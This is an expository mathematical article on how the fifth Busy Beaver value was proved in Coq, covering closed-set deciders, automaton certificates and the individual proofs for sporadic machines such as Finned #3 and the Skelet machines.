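From a blank tape, this machine builds a block of 1s and runs back and forth across it. Suppose it is in state A on the blank cell just to the left of a block with an even number of 1s. It writes a 1, crosses the block to the right in state B, writes another 1 at the far end and turns back. On the way left it alternates between states C and A. The block has grown by two, so its length is still even, and the machine reaches the blank cell at the left end in state A, ready for another round. If the length were ever odd at this point, the machine would arrive in state C, which has no rule for reading a 0, and would halt. (The 1989 champion has a similar weakness, but it depends on the remainder after division by 3, and its luck runs out.)

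To prove that this even-block machine never halts, number the cells of the block from the left, starting at 1, and consider four kinds of configuration, with nothing else on the tape:

- state A on the blank cell to the left of a block of even length, which may be zero;
- state B on any cell after the first in a block of odd length, or on the blank cell just after the block;
- state C on an odd-numbered cell of a block of even length;
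- state A on an even-numbered cell of a block of even length.

The blank starting tape is of the first kind, with a block of length zero. One step from any configuration on the list leads to another on the list. For example, when the machine is in state B at the blank cell after a block of length 7, it writes an eighth 1 and moves to cell 7 in state C. The machine never reads a 0 in state C in any configuration on the list, so none of them is a halting configuration.

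A set of configurations is closed if it contains the starting configuration, contains the successor of each of its members, and contains no halting configuration. A machine with a closed set never halts. Its run starts in the set, and each step from a configuration in the set leads to another configuration in the set, so by induction the machine never reaches a halting configuration. Blanchard and colleagues call this framework Closed Tape Language and attribute the idea to Marxen and Buntrock.

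The same argument works for any safety property if the third condition excludes bad configurations instead of halting ones. People who verify software call such a set an inductive invariant.

### Why a larger set is easier to find

Every machine that runs forever has a closed set, because the configurations it visits satisfy all three conditions. But that set is usually infinite, and computing its members one at a time means running the machine. A decider searches for a larger set with a short description, so that a computer can check the three conditions in finite time. Computer scientists call the larger set an over-approximation and call the general technique abstract interpretation. Some methods for verifying neural networks also use this technique, with ranges of numbers in place of sets of tapes.

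The larger set may include configurations that the machine never reaches. If one of these is a halting configuration, the third condition fails, and the decider answers UNKNOWN because it cannot determine whether the machine would reach it. The decider also answers UNKNOWN if the set is still growing when the decider hits a limit on size or time.

Spurious configurations can make a proof fail, but they can't make the method miss a real halting configuration, because the set includes every configuration the machine visits. An UNKNOWN answer is therefore no evidence that a machine halts, and the deciders answer HALT only after running a machine until it stops. A bug in a decider could still produce a false NONHALT, so *Coq-BB5* includes a proof for each decider that its HALT and NONHALT answers are always correct.

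No single kind of closed set can work for every nonhalting machine if a program can list and check descriptions of the sets. If one did, a program could decide whether any machine halts by running the machine while trying the descriptions one after another, until either the machine stopped or a description passed the check. Turing proved that no program can decide this for all machines.

### Loops

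The simplest way for a machine to run forever is to return to an earlier configuration. Blanchard and colleagues call a machine that does this a Cycler. Their example, 1RB---_0RC0LE_1LD0LA_1LB1RB_1LC1RC, ends up in a loop of four steps on two neighbouring cells:

| State | Symbol read | Head at cell | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | −2 | 0LE |
| E | 1 | −3 | 1RC |
| C | 0 | −2 | 1LD |
| D | 1 | −3 | 1RB |

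After the fourth step, both cells hold 1s again and the machine is back in state B at cell −2.

A Translated Cycler also repeats the same actions, but each time further along the tape. The machine 1RB---_1LB1LC_0RD0RC_1LE1RE_1LA0LE eventually repeats the same eight steps, each time two cells further right. It never returns to an earlier configuration, so comparing whole configurations would not detect the loop. Translated Cyclers make up about 86 per cent of the loops that the decider found.

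Shen Lin described a test for Translated Cyclers in 1963. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes the collaboration's earlier decider, which uses a similar idea. The decider compares moments when the head is in the same state and reaches a cell further out on the same side than any before. Between two such moments, the head may go back some distance from the first of these cells. If the tape within that distance of the head is the same at both moments, the machine will repeat the same steps forever.

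*Coq-BB5* introduced a test that doesn't compare tapes at all. It needs only the machine's history, which consists of the state, the symbol read and the head's position at each step. The test works as follows:

1. Run the machine for a chosen number of steps, L. If it halts, answer HALT.
2. For each length l up to half of L, check whether the last l steps have the same states and symbols, in the same order, as the l steps before them.
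3. If they do, look at where the head was when each of the two stretches began. If it was at the same cell, the machine is a Cycler.
4. If the head was at the rightmost cell reached so far at the start of both stretches, or at the leftmost cell both times, the machine is a Translated Cycler.
5. Otherwise, move the start of both stretches back by one step, check that they still match, and try again.

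The even-block machine shows why step 4 needs the condition about the edge. While that machine crosses its block to the right, it reads a 1 in state B at every step, so the history repeats and the head moves one cell further each time. The repetition stops at the end of the block, so a repeated history doesn't guarantee that the same symbols lie ahead. But when the head is at the rightmost cell reached so far, every cell beyond it is blank.

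To see why this is enough, suppose the second stretch began d cells to the right of the first. The same states and symbols call for the same rules, so the second stretch also ends d cells to the right of where it began, and in the same state. We only have to show that the machine now reads the same symbol as it did at the start of the second stretch. There are two cases:

- The head visited its present cell during the second stretch. It then made the matching visit, d cells to the left, during the first stretch. The machine wrote the same symbol on both last visits, so it reads the same symbol now.
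- The head did not visit its present cell during the second stretch. That cell lies beyond the edge of the tape used before the second stretch began, so it is blank. For the same reason, the machine read a blank at the start of the second stretch.

Either way, the next step also repeats, and the same argument applies to the step after that. For a Cycler, d is zero, so only the first case can occur.

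With L set to 130, this test found 126,950,828 nonhalting machines. Raising L to 4,100 added 43,269, and two more needed a limit of 1,050,000. In all, Loops accounts for 95.48 per cent of the nonhalting machines. It misses a loop that starts too late or takes too long to repeat, as Skelet #1's does. It also misses every machine that never settles into a fixed pattern of steps, including the even-block machine, whose rounds keep getting longer.

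### n-gram Closed Position Set

The next decider tracks only a small part of the tape. It records a local configuration, which consists of the machine's state, the symbol under the head and the n-gram (a string of n symbols) on each side.

Georgi Georgiev's 2003 program used an earlier version of the method, in which the decider examines the tape through a window of three segments and records which segments can be neighbours. A collaborator known as savask reconstructed it in 2022 in *The closed position set decider, reverse-engineered from Skelet's program*. According to bbchallenge's *NGram CPS*, Nathan Fenner introduced the simpler n-gram version in February 2023, and mxdys improved it in April 2024.

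When the head moves, the view moves with it. For example, with n = 3, the local configuration 011 (B0) 100 means that the machine is in state B reading a 0. If the rule is 1RC, the machine writes a 1, moves right and switches to state C, which gives 111 (C1) 00 followed by an unknown symbol. The decider fills the gap from a collection of n-grams already found further out on the right. If the collection includes both 000 and 001, the decider adds both 111 (C1) 000 and 111 (C1) 001 to its local configurations. It also adds the old left string, 011, to a second collection, which it uses in the same way when the head moves left.

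The decider starts with a blank view and keeps applying the rules. Whenever either collection grows, it rechecks the earlier local configurations, because there may be new ways to fill their gaps. If it needs a missing rule, it returns UNKNOWN. If a full pass adds nothing new, the set is closed and the decider returns NONHALT.

We can work through the whole procedure for a machine with only two rules, 1RB when it reads a 0 in state A and 1RA when it reads a 0 in state B. With n = 1, both collections start with just the symbol 0.

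| Local configuration | Rule | Next local configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (A0) 0 | 1RB | 1 (B0) 0 |
| 1 (B0) 0 | 1RA | 1 (A0) 0 |
| 1 (A0) 0 | 1RB | 1 (B0) 0, already on the list |

The head never moves left, so the right-hand collection never gains a 1 and every new symbol on the right is a 0. The left-hand collection gains a 1, but the decider never has to use it. The set closes after three local configurations. In all three, the head reads a 0, and the machine lacks rules only for reading a 1, so it never halts.

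These three entries stand for infinitely many configurations. The cells to the right of the head must all be blank, but those beyond its left neighbour may hold any mixture of 0s and 1s. The real machine leaves an unbroken row of 1s behind it, so it never reaches most of these configurations. Including them does not invalidate the proof here because none of them leads to a missing rule.

### How a spurious configuration blocks a proof

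With the even-block machine, the same method fails. With n = 1, the trouble starts from a local configuration that really occurs:

1. In the middle of a block, the machine is in state C on a 1, with a 1 on each side. The local configuration is 1 (C1) 1.
2. The rule is 1LA, so the head moves left to another 1, in state A. The decider now needs a new left neighbour. It has seen both 0s and 1s further out on the left, so it adds both 0 (A1) 1 and 1 (A1) 1.
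3. The first of these is spurious. It puts the machine in state A on the leftmost 1 of the block, but the real machine always reaches that cell in state C.
4. From 0 (A1) 1, the rule 1LC moves the head to a 0 in state C. There is no rule for this, so the decider answers UNKNOWN.

A larger n doesn't help. If the block is long enough, there are n 1s to the left of the head, and the decider doesn't record whether the number of 1s beyond them is odd or even. It has to allow for both, and one leads to the machine reading a 0 in state C. savask also notes that larger segments don't always make the original method more powerful.

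Storing more information on the tape does help. In one variant, each cell holds its symbol and a short list of the machine's most recent visits to that cell, each recorded as the machine's state and the symbol it read. The extra information doesn't change what the machine does, since its rules still depend only on its state and the symbol. So if the machine with these notes never halts, neither does the original.

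For the even-block machine, two visits per cell are enough. After the machine crosses the block to the right in state B, each cell still has a record of the previous crossing to the left, and these records alternate between A and C along the block. On the next crossing to the left, the machine is in state C where it was previously in state A, and vice versa. The leftmost 1 is new and has only the record of being written, so the decider can tell it apart from the rest.

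With n = 2, the decider tracks which records occur next to each other, so it never puts the machine in state A on the leftmost 1. The set closes after 25 local configurations, and the decider returns NONHALT.

But notes make the search larger. Without them, a five-state machine has at most 10 × 4ⁿ local configurations, or 160 for n = 2. With notes on two visits per cell, a cell can be in 111 different conditions instead of two, which allows about 84 billion local configurations. Most never arise, but *Coq-BB5* stops the search if the set grows beyond a limit, which is 1,600 for this variant with n = 2.

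Another variant stores every combination of state and symbol that has occurred at a cell, ordered by how recently each last occurred. A five-state machine has only ten such combinations, so the list never exceeds ten entries, but it can retain a visit from long ago that a fixed-length list would have dropped.

| Variant | Nonhalting machines settled |
|---|---|
| No notes | 5,117,867 |
| Fixed number of recent visits | 887,093 |
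| Most recent visit of each kind | 182 |
| Total | 6,005,142 |

These totals come from Blanchard and colleagues' detailed list of every decider setting. Their summary table has four fewer in the first row. The method settles 99.89 per cent of the nonhalting machines that Loops leaves unsettled. The last variant settles few machines, but at least one of them, whose tape forms a fractal-like pattern, has no known solution with either of the other variants.

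### Repeated Word List

Some machines build long stretches of tape that repeat a short string. The Repeated Word List decider, which mxdys introduced with *Coq-BB5*, describes such a stretch without recording its exact length. It cuts the tape into fixed-length blocks, counting outwards from the head, and groups identical neighbouring blocks. If a block occurs at least T times in a row, the decider replaces the exact number with "T or more".

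For example, with blocks of two symbols and T = 3, the string 010101 becomes "three or more copies of 01", while 1111 remains "two copies of 11". A single description containing "three or more" covers infinitely many tapes.

The decider then runs the machine on these descriptions. When the head faces an ordinary block, it simulates the machine until the head leaves the block on one side or the other. When the head faces "T or more" copies of a block, the decider separates the nearest copy and has to consider two possibilities for the rest:

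- exactly T − 1 copies remain;
- T or more copies remain.

The decider follows both branches, which together cover every case because a row of at least T copies has at least T − 1 left after losing one. The second branch may lead back to a description already on the list, which is how a finite list can cover a row of any length. If every branch leads back to the list and none needs a missing rule, the machine never halts.

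savask, in *Reproduction of mxdys' repeated blocks decider*, handles the branch slightly differently. Each copy that the head uses up lowers the minimum by one, so "three or more" becomes "two or more", and the simulation splits only at "zero or more", into one case with another copy and one with none. This is equally valid, since it also covers every possible length.

In either version, the list contains only the configurations in which the head stands between blocks, so it leaves out most of the steps. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues explain that this is still a proof if the list contains a configuration reached later from the start and, for each member, a configuration reached later from that member. This works because adding every configuration that leads to a member gives a closed set in the strict sense.

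This method can handle the even-block machine without notes on the tape. With the tape split into pairs of symbols and T = 2, a long block of 1s becomes "two or more copies of 11", which always has an even length. If the machine enters a pair from the right in state A, it reads the first 1 in state A and the second in state C, then leaves in state A. It therefore reaches the blank cell beyond the pairs in state A, however many pairs there are.

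In every other round the block is misaligned with the pairs, so the tape reads 01, then copies of 11, then 10. The machine now enters and leaves each full pair in state C. At the last pair, 01, it reads the 1 in state C and the 0 in state A. It never reads a 0 in state C, and the list closes. With blocks of one symbol, "T or more 1s" would include both odd and even lengths, and the decider would return UNKNOWN for any T.

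The block length therefore has to suit the machine. The 6,577 five-state machines this method settles need blocks of 1 to 38 symbols and values of T from 2 to 4. Their lists have 845 descriptions on average, but the longest has 143,181. The decider also stops without a result if the head spends more than 320 steps inside the blocks being simulated. The head could stay there forever, which would prove that the machine never halts, but *Coq-BB5* doesn't check for this.

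### Deciders that the final proof left out

The collaboration wrote many more deciders than the proof needed. bbchallenge's *Massively Collaborative Research* lists 39 contributions under the heading "Decider", although many are independent reproductions of the same method. Before *Coq-BB5*, the project accepted a decider only if another contributor had reproduced its results and someone had written a proof that it was correct. These checks were useful. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues report that collaborators found a bug in the first program for a method called Backward Reasoning.

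Backward Reasoning starts from the missing rule and asks how the machine could have got there. In one of their examples, a five-state machine halts only if it reads a 0 in state C. Its run from a blank tape looks extremely complicated, but the proof takes three backward steps:

1. The only way into state C is the rule 1LC, for reading a 0 in state B. Before halting, the machine must therefore have been in state B, one cell to the right.
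2. The only way into state B is the rule 1RB, for reading a 0 in state A. Before that, it must have been in state A, back on the cell where it is supposed to halt.
3. That rule writes a 1 on the cell, but the machine has to find a 0 there in order to halt. This is a contradiction.

The machine can't halt after a run long enough to include these steps, and simulation shows that it doesn't halt sooner. Other machines may have several possible previous steps, so the decider has to find a contradiction on every branch.

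The Halting Segment decider follows a fixed stretch of tape and allows for anything the machine could do outside it. It fails on the nonhalting machine 1RB---_1LC0RB_1LB1LA no matter how long the stretch is.

Another decider looks for "bouncers", which run back and forth across a pattern that grows by a fixed amount each time. The even-block machine is a bouncer that returns to the left end of its block after 3, 10, 21 and 36 steps, so the gaps between returns are 7, 11 and 15 steps and grow by four each time. The decider uses this kind of regularity to guess the repeating parts of the tape, then proves by induction that they keep growing. *Coq-BB5* does not need this decider because its other methods settle the same machines.

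### Why the cheap methods run first

*Coq-BB5* tries its deciders in a fixed order and stops as soon as one determines whether the machine halts. A slow decider therefore runs only on the machines that the faster ones leave undecided. In this table, the number after "n-gram" is n, and "visits" is the number of recent visits that each cell records.

| Decider and setting | Machines settled | Machines left |
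|---|---|---|
| Loops, 130 steps | 175,318,263 | 6,067,526 |
| n-gram 1 | 3,291,498 | 2,776,028 |
| n-gram 2 | 1,328,432 | 1,447,596 |
| n-gram 3 | 497,142 | 950,454 |
| n-gram 2, two visits | 681,789 | 268,665 |
| n-gram 3, two visits | 91,101 | 177,564 |
| Loops, 4,100 steps | 55,545 | 122,019 |
| n-gram 2 and 3, four to eight visits | 113,767 | 8,252 |
| Methods and settings chosen for each machine | 8,252 | 0 |

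The first pass takes at most 130 steps per machine and settles nearly 97 per cent of the list. The longer Loops test runs much later, when 177,564 machines are left. Running it straight after the first pass would mean testing 6,067,526 machines, about 34 times as many, most of which the n-gram method can settle with at most a few hundred local configurations.

Changing the order would change the running time but not the value of S(5), since every decider gives only correct definite answers. It would also change how many machines each decider settles. The machine with two rules from the n-gram example is a Translated Cycler, so Loops would settle it first in practice. The yields therefore don't measure how powerful each method would be on its own. In the order that *Coq-BB5* uses, they are:

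| Decider | Nonhalting | Halting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 | 175,373,810 |
| n-gram Closed Position Set | 6,005,142 | 0 | 6,005,142 |
| Repeated Word List | 6,577 | 0 | 6,577 |

*Coq-BB5* contains a table that lists the method to use on each of the last 8,252 machines. Most entries give a decider with particular settings, including all 6,577 uses of Repeated Word List and 1,413 uses of the n-gram method. Blanchard and colleagues report that the Repeated Word List settings came from a grid search, which tries many combinations of block length and T until one works. *Coq BB5 aux notes* (mxdys, 2024) identifies the C++ program that ran this search. The program also includes the n-gram method with notes.

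Nobody has to trust that program, because Coq runs the decider again with the setting from the table. A bad setting would make the decider return UNKNOWN and leave a gap in the proof. The search can therefore use any shortcut or guess, as long as the final check is sound.

These three deciders are enough for four-state machines. Loops settles 838,066 of the 858,909 machines on the four-state list, the n-gram method settles 20,841, and Repeated Word List settles the last two. Brady had to inspect 218 machines by hand to prove the four-state value in 1983. With five states, the three deciders leave 260 machines. Of these, 183 eventually halt, which can be shown by simulating them for up to 47,176,870 steps. The other 77 run forever and need a different kind of proof.

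## The programs that needed a certificate or a proof of their own

Loops and the n-gram method settle all but 6,837 of the 181,385,789 machines on the list, or about one machine in 26,500 left over. Blanchard and colleagues divide the rest as follows:

| Method | Machines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Word List, with settings stored for each machine | 6,577 | never halt |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | halt |
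| Finite Automata Reduction | 23 | never halt |
| Weighted Finite Automata Reduction | 17 | never halt |
| Reduction to another machine | 24 | never halt |
| Individual proof | 13 | never halt |

The last four rows contain the 77 nonhalting machines that the three main deciders leave.

### Finding a certificate and checking it

Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. The factors are a certificate, a finite object that is hard to find but easy to check. *Coq-BB5* stores a certificate for 40 of the 77 machines. Each certificate describes a closed set, or the configurations outside one, and so proves that its machine never halts.

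A decider has to both find such a set and check it. For these 40 machines, *Coq-BB5* includes only a verifier, which checks sets that other programs or people found beforehand. As with the stored settings for Repeated Word List, nobody has to trust the search, because Coq has checked a proof that the verifier is correct.

Some certificates came from several weeks of trying automata essentially by brute force. Contributors translated others from undocumented methods and wrote a few by hand. Separating the search for a certificate from the check would also suit an agent whose developer has time for a long search but whose users have time only for a quick check.

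### Finite Automata Reduction

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a fixed number of states and no tape to write on, so its current state is its only record of what it has read. It accepts the string if it finishes in one of its accepting states. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, or none, and accepts if at least one sequence of moves reads the whole string and ends in an accepting state.

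To give a Turing machine's configuration to an automaton, we write out the tape and put the machine's state just before the cell under the head. For example, 01B10 means the machine is in state B reading a 1, with 01 to its left and a 0 to its right. The blank starting configuration is A0. The method works with tapes that contain finitely many 1s, which covers every configuration reachable from a blank tape.

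Finite Automata Reduction looks for an automaton that accepts every configuration from which the machine eventually halts, and possibly some others. If it rejects the starting configuration, the machine never halts. A certificate must meet four conditions:

- Adding or removing 0s at either end of the string makes no difference to the answer.
- The automaton accepts every configuration in which the machine needs a missing rule.
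- If it accepts the configuration after a step, it also accepts the one before.
- It rejects the blank starting configuration.

The second and third conditions guarantee that the automaton accepts every configuration that leads to halting. It accepts those that halt at the next step, so it also accepts those one step before them, and so on. The configurations it rejects form a closed set.

The machine with just two rules from the n-gram example gives a small certificate. It writes a 1 and moves right whenever it reads a 0, alternating between states A and B, and has no rule for reading a 1. It eventually halts if there is a 1 anywhere at or to the right of the head. An automaton with three states can recognise this:

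| Automaton state | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: has not reached the head | P | P | Q |
| Q: has passed the head, no 1 since | Q | R | none |
| R: has found a 1 (accepts) | R | R | none |

On the starting configuration, A0, the automaton goes from P to Q and stays there, so it rejects.

A program checks the third condition with matrices. Let M(x) be a grid of 0s and 1s that has a 1 in row i and column j if reading x can take the automaton from state i to state j. Multiplying two of these matrices, with "or" in place of addition, gives the possible moves for two symbols in a row. Suppose the Turing machine, in state f and reading r, writes w, moves right and enters state t. The string contains fr before the step and wt in the same place afterwards, so the condition is

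M(f)M(r) ≥ M(w)M(t),

which must hold for every entry. Any route through the automaton on the later string is then also available on the earlier one.

For the rule 1RB in state A, the inequality becomes M(A)M(0) ≥ M(1)M(B). Both products have a single 1, in row P and column Q, so the inequality holds. A rule that moves left needs two similar inequalities, one for each symbol that could be in the cell to the left. A machine with nine rules therefore needs at most 18 inequalities, however long it runs or far its tape extends.

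The search is much harder. If an automaton has n states, and each state has exactly one next state for 0 and one for 1, there are n²ⁿ possible tables, counting duplicates. That is about 2.2 billion for six states and 10²⁰ for ten. *Coq-BB5* stores an automaton of this simpler kind for each machine, and the verifier builds the full nondeterministic one from it. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues describe the complete decider, including the search.

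Blanchard and colleagues call a machine regular if a finite automaton can describe a closed set that proves the machine never halts. Any such proof can be rewritten as a Finite Automata Reduction certificate, so a search through larger and larger automata will eventually find a certificate for any regular machine, though it might take far too long. The search will never succeed for an irregular machine.

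### Adding a running count

No finite automaton accepts exactly the strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, such as 01, 0011 and 000111 (written 0ⁿ1ⁿ). An automaton has only finitely many states, so two different numbers of 0s, say i and j, must leave it in the same state (or the same set of possible states). Any further input then gives the same result in both cases. So if the automaton accepts i 0s followed by i 1s, it also accepts j 0s followed by i 1s, even though the numbers of 0s and 1s differ.

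A weighted automaton with two states and a running total can recognize a string of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. It adds 1 to the total for each 0 and subtracts 1 for each 1. It switches to the second state at the first 1 and has no move for a 0 after that. It accepts if it finishes in the second state with a total of zero.

A contributor known as Iijil developed Weighted Finite Automata Reduction, which uses two weighted automata. One reads the tape from the left end towards the head, and the other from the right. The verifier records the states in which they finish, the Turing machine's state, the symbol under the head and limits on the automata's combined weight. Starting from the blank tape, it lists every such description that can follow from one already listed. If there are no more to add and none includes a halting configuration, the machine never halts.

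The totals rule out descriptions that no tape can fit. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, the machine halts if it reads a 1 in state A. If the verifier ignored the totals, it would reach this situation in four steps from a description that it has to include. But the description after the first step requires a total of at least 2. The left automaton's state means that its total must be exactly 0, and the right automaton's state means that its total can't be above 0. No tape satisfies all three requirements, so the verifier discards this description and never reaches the halting one.

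Most of the 17 weighted certificates came from a brute-force search and have fewer than ten states in each automaton. The exceptions are the certificates for machines nicknamed Helices because a picture of their tape over time resembles a double helix. Contributors built these by hand, with about 50 states on each side. The verifier treats both kinds the same way.

Blanchard and colleagues strongly suspect that all 17 machines are irregular, because an intensive search found no ordinary automaton for any of them. The search doesn't prove this, since a larger automaton might still work. Regular methods were enough for four-state machines.

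### Using one proof for two machines

Another 24 machines needed no new argument because each of them soon behaves exactly like a machine that already has a proof. All 24 begin by writing a 0, which leaves the tape blank. One example is 0RB0LD_1RC1RE_1LA1RC_1LC1LD_---0RB. After one step, it is in state B on a blank tape. If we rename B as A, C as B and A as C, we get this table:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
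|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1RE |
| B | 1LC | 1RB |
| C | 0RA | 0LD |
| D | 1LB | 1LD |
| E | no rule | 0RA |

The resulting machine, Finned #3, has an individual proof that it never halts. The original machine reaches the same configurations one step later, except for the state names and tape position, so it never halts either. *Coq-BB5* calls this conversion 1RB-reduction, after the first rule of the resulting machine, and includes a proof that it is valid.

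Of the 24 machines, nine reuse a certificate from Finite Automata Reduction, 14 a weighted one, and one the proof for Finned #3. The 77 machines therefore needed 53 certificates and individual proofs in total.

### Finned Machines: a relation among three numbers

The remaining 13 are the sporadic machines. Five of them, the Finned Machines, store three numbers as strings of repeated symbols and keep a fixed relation between the numbers. Finned #3, whose table appears above, is one example.

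From time to time, its tape consists of i copies of 10, then m 1s, then a single 0, called the gap, and then r 1s. At those times, the machine is in state D on the cell just left of the gap.

If i is at least 1, the machine makes a pass:

1. It moves left across the m 1s to the nearest copy of 10 and changes its 0 to a 1.
2. It moves right in state B until it reaches the gap, and writes a 1 there.
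3. It steps left in state C and erases the 1 it finds, which makes a new gap.

Each pass lowers i by 1 and raises both m and r by 1.

If i is 0, the machine resets. It adds two 1s at the left end of the block, then crosses the block, now m + 2 ones long, from left to right, alternating between states A and E and erasing every second 1. If m is even, it reaches the gap in state A, fills it and continues. If m is odd, it reaches the gap in state E, which has no rule for reading a 0, and halts. A successful reset sets i to (m + 2)/2, m to the old value of r, and r to 1.

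| After step | i | m | r | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 1 0 1 |
| 19 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 11 0 11 |
| 33 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1010 11 0 1 |
| 42 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 111 0 11 |
| 53 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1111 0 111 |
| 72 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 101010 111 0 1 |

In every row, m = i + 2r − 2. A pass raises both sides of this equation by 1. Just before a reset, i is 0, so m is 2r − 2, which is even, and the machine doesn't halt. The reset sets both i and m to the old value of r, and r to 1, so the equation still holds. By induction, Finned #3 never halts.

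The machine always halts if its tape breaks the relation. Let d = m − (i + 2r − 2). A pass leaves d unchanged, and a reset replaces it with −d/2. The machine halts at the first reset for which d is odd. Unless d starts at 0, this must happen eventually, because 0 is the only whole number that can be halved forever.

This also explains why an ordinary automaton can't certify the machine. Right after a reset, the tape has k copies of 10, then k 1s, then 01, and k takes every value from 1 upwards. An automaton describing a closed set would have to accept all of these configurations and reject any in which the first two numbers differ, because those eventually halt. A finite automaton can't check whether two unlimited numbers are equal, which is also why it can't recognise 0ⁿ1ⁿ. *Machine #10756090, also known as Finned 3, is irregular* (Iijil, 2023) reaches the same conclusion.

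To prove that these machines never halt, someone therefore had to identify the three numbers and the relation between them. Justin Blanchard did this for all five machines and built certificates by hand, which resemble the weighted ones. Maja Kądziołka, who maintained a collection of Coq proofs called busycoq, translated Blanchard's certificates into Coq.

### Shift Overflow Counters: surviving the reset

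Another family of five machines, Skelet #15, #26, #33, #34 and #35, keeps two binary counters, one at each end of the tape. A counter adds 1 to a number in binary, so 1011 becomes 1100. When every digit is 1, the next number doesn't fit and the counter overflows.

These machines alternate between two phases. In the counter phase, they increase the counters. An overflow starts a more complicated reset phase, which rearranges the tape before counting can resume. If a counter overflows again during the reset, the machine halts.

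Simulation gives little help with the long-term behaviour because resets become much rarer as the counters grow. A binary counter with n digits takes up to 2ⁿ increments to overflow, which is over a million for 20 digits, so a long run may contain only a few resets.

The proof needed an invariant for the reset phase, a fact about the counters that stays true throughout the reset and rules out another overflow. Shawn Ligocki analysed the family, gave an informal proof for Skelet #34 and made conjectures about the other four. Jason Yuen and Kądziołka then proved all five cases in Coq.

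### Skelet #1: rules for skipping ahead

Skelet #1 was difficult because its final repetition begins only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps. To reach it, researchers had to simulate the machine in units larger than single steps. One shortcut, called a stride, advances the counters on the tape many times at once. Another, the uni-cycle, skips a longer pattern that contains many strides. According to BusyBeaverWiki, some blocks occur up to 10¹⁹ times in a row, so the simulator has to store a block and a count instead of every copy.

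Ligocki and Kropitz (2023), in *Skelet #1 is infinite ... we think*, announced the result in March 2023. The doubt in the title was reasonable, because a small mistake in a shortcut could have sent the simulation to a configuration that the real machine never reaches. Kądziołka removed this doubt in August with a Coq development of 1,628 lines, which *Skelet #1 is a translated cycler* describes. It proves three things:

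- From a blank tape, the machine reaches a configuration that the simulator's shorthand can describe.
- Whenever the simulator goes from one configuration to another, the real machine does so too.
- If the simulator's test for the final cycle succeeds, the machine never halts.

For the last of these, Kądziołka had to show that one round of the cycle takes at least one step. Without this condition, the argument would prove nothing, since any configuration returns to itself after zero steps.

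The simulator found the cycle after 87,637,653 of its own steps, each covering about 6 × 10⁴³ machine steps on average. One part of the program estimates how many strides it can take at once. This estimate needs no proof, because if it is too high, the verified part rejects the shortcut and the simulation only runs more slowly. The automaton certificates separate guessing from checking in the same way.

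Skelet #1 required less explanation than the other sporadic machines. Researchers had to understand why each shortcut was valid, but they found out where the shortcuts led by running the simulator.

### Skelet #10: two counters that stay in step

Skelet #10 also keeps a counter at each end of its tape, but it counts with Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), where each is the sum of the previous two. By Zeckendorf's theorem, every positive whole number can be written in exactly one way as a sum of different Fibonacci numbers that includes no two neighbours in the sequence.

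For example, 17 = 13 + 3 + 1. If we write a 1 for each Fibonacci number used and a 0 for each one left out, we get:

| Number | 13 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To add 1 to 17 = 13 + 3 + 1, we replace the final 1 with a 2, which gives 13 + 3 + 2. Since 3 and 2 are neighbours, we then replace them with 5 to get 13 + 5. Some numbers need several replacements. For example, adding 1 to 12 = 8 + 3 + 1 gives 8 + 3 + 2, then 8 + 5, and finally 13.

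BusyBeaverWiki's *Skelet 10* shows that the right side of the machine's tape changes exactly according to these rules. The left side counts in the same way with a slightly different encoding. The machine halts if the two counters ever disagree, so to prove that it runs forever, the proof has to show that they always match.

Skelet #10 is the only known five-state machine with two Fibonacci counters. Several others have only one, and the n-gram method settles at least one of those machines automatically, so Fibonacci counting alone doesn't make Skelet #10 difficult. Dan Briggs and Ligocki analysed the machine independently, and Kądziołka formalised Ligocki's proof.

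### Skelet #17: a number hidden in a list

The last five-state machine to get a formal proof was Skelet #17. Its tape represents a list of whole numbers, with each number n stored as n copies of 10 and a single 1 between neighbouring numbers. savask worked out how the list changes in 2023. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, starts from the list 0, 2, 4, 0 and restates the rules as follows:

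- If the last entry is −1, remove it.
- If every entry is even and the first two are both 0, halt.
- If every entry is even but the first two are not both 0, add 1 to the first entry, subtract 1 from the last, and put two 0s at the front.
- If only the first entry is odd, add 1 to it and put a 0 at the front. Xu calls this an overflow.
- Otherwise, find the rightmost odd entry, add 1 to the entry on its left, and subtract 1 from the last entry.

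(The tape never holds −1 copies of anything. The −1 appears only because Xu splits some changes into two stages.)

Looking at which entries are odd reveals a pattern in the list's seemingly haphazard changes. Writing 0 for each even entry and 1 for each odd one, leaving out the last entry, gives a number in Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which each differs from the next in just one digit. The Gray codes for 0 to 7 are 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100.

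Here are the first 12 changes, with the number that the odd and even entries encode:

| List | Encoded number |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, −1 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 1, 3, 2 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 0 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4, −1 | 8 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3, 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 4, 0 | 0 |

The encoded number jumps to 7, halves to 3 (rounding down), counts up to 8, halves to 4 and counts down to 0. At the end, every entry is even again, and the only change from the starting list is that the first entry is 2 higher.

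Xu proves that most of these rounds have exactly two halvings and raise a single entry by 2. Which entry a round raises depends on how many times 2 divides certain numbers reached at the halvings. The proof can therefore skip whole rounds at a time.

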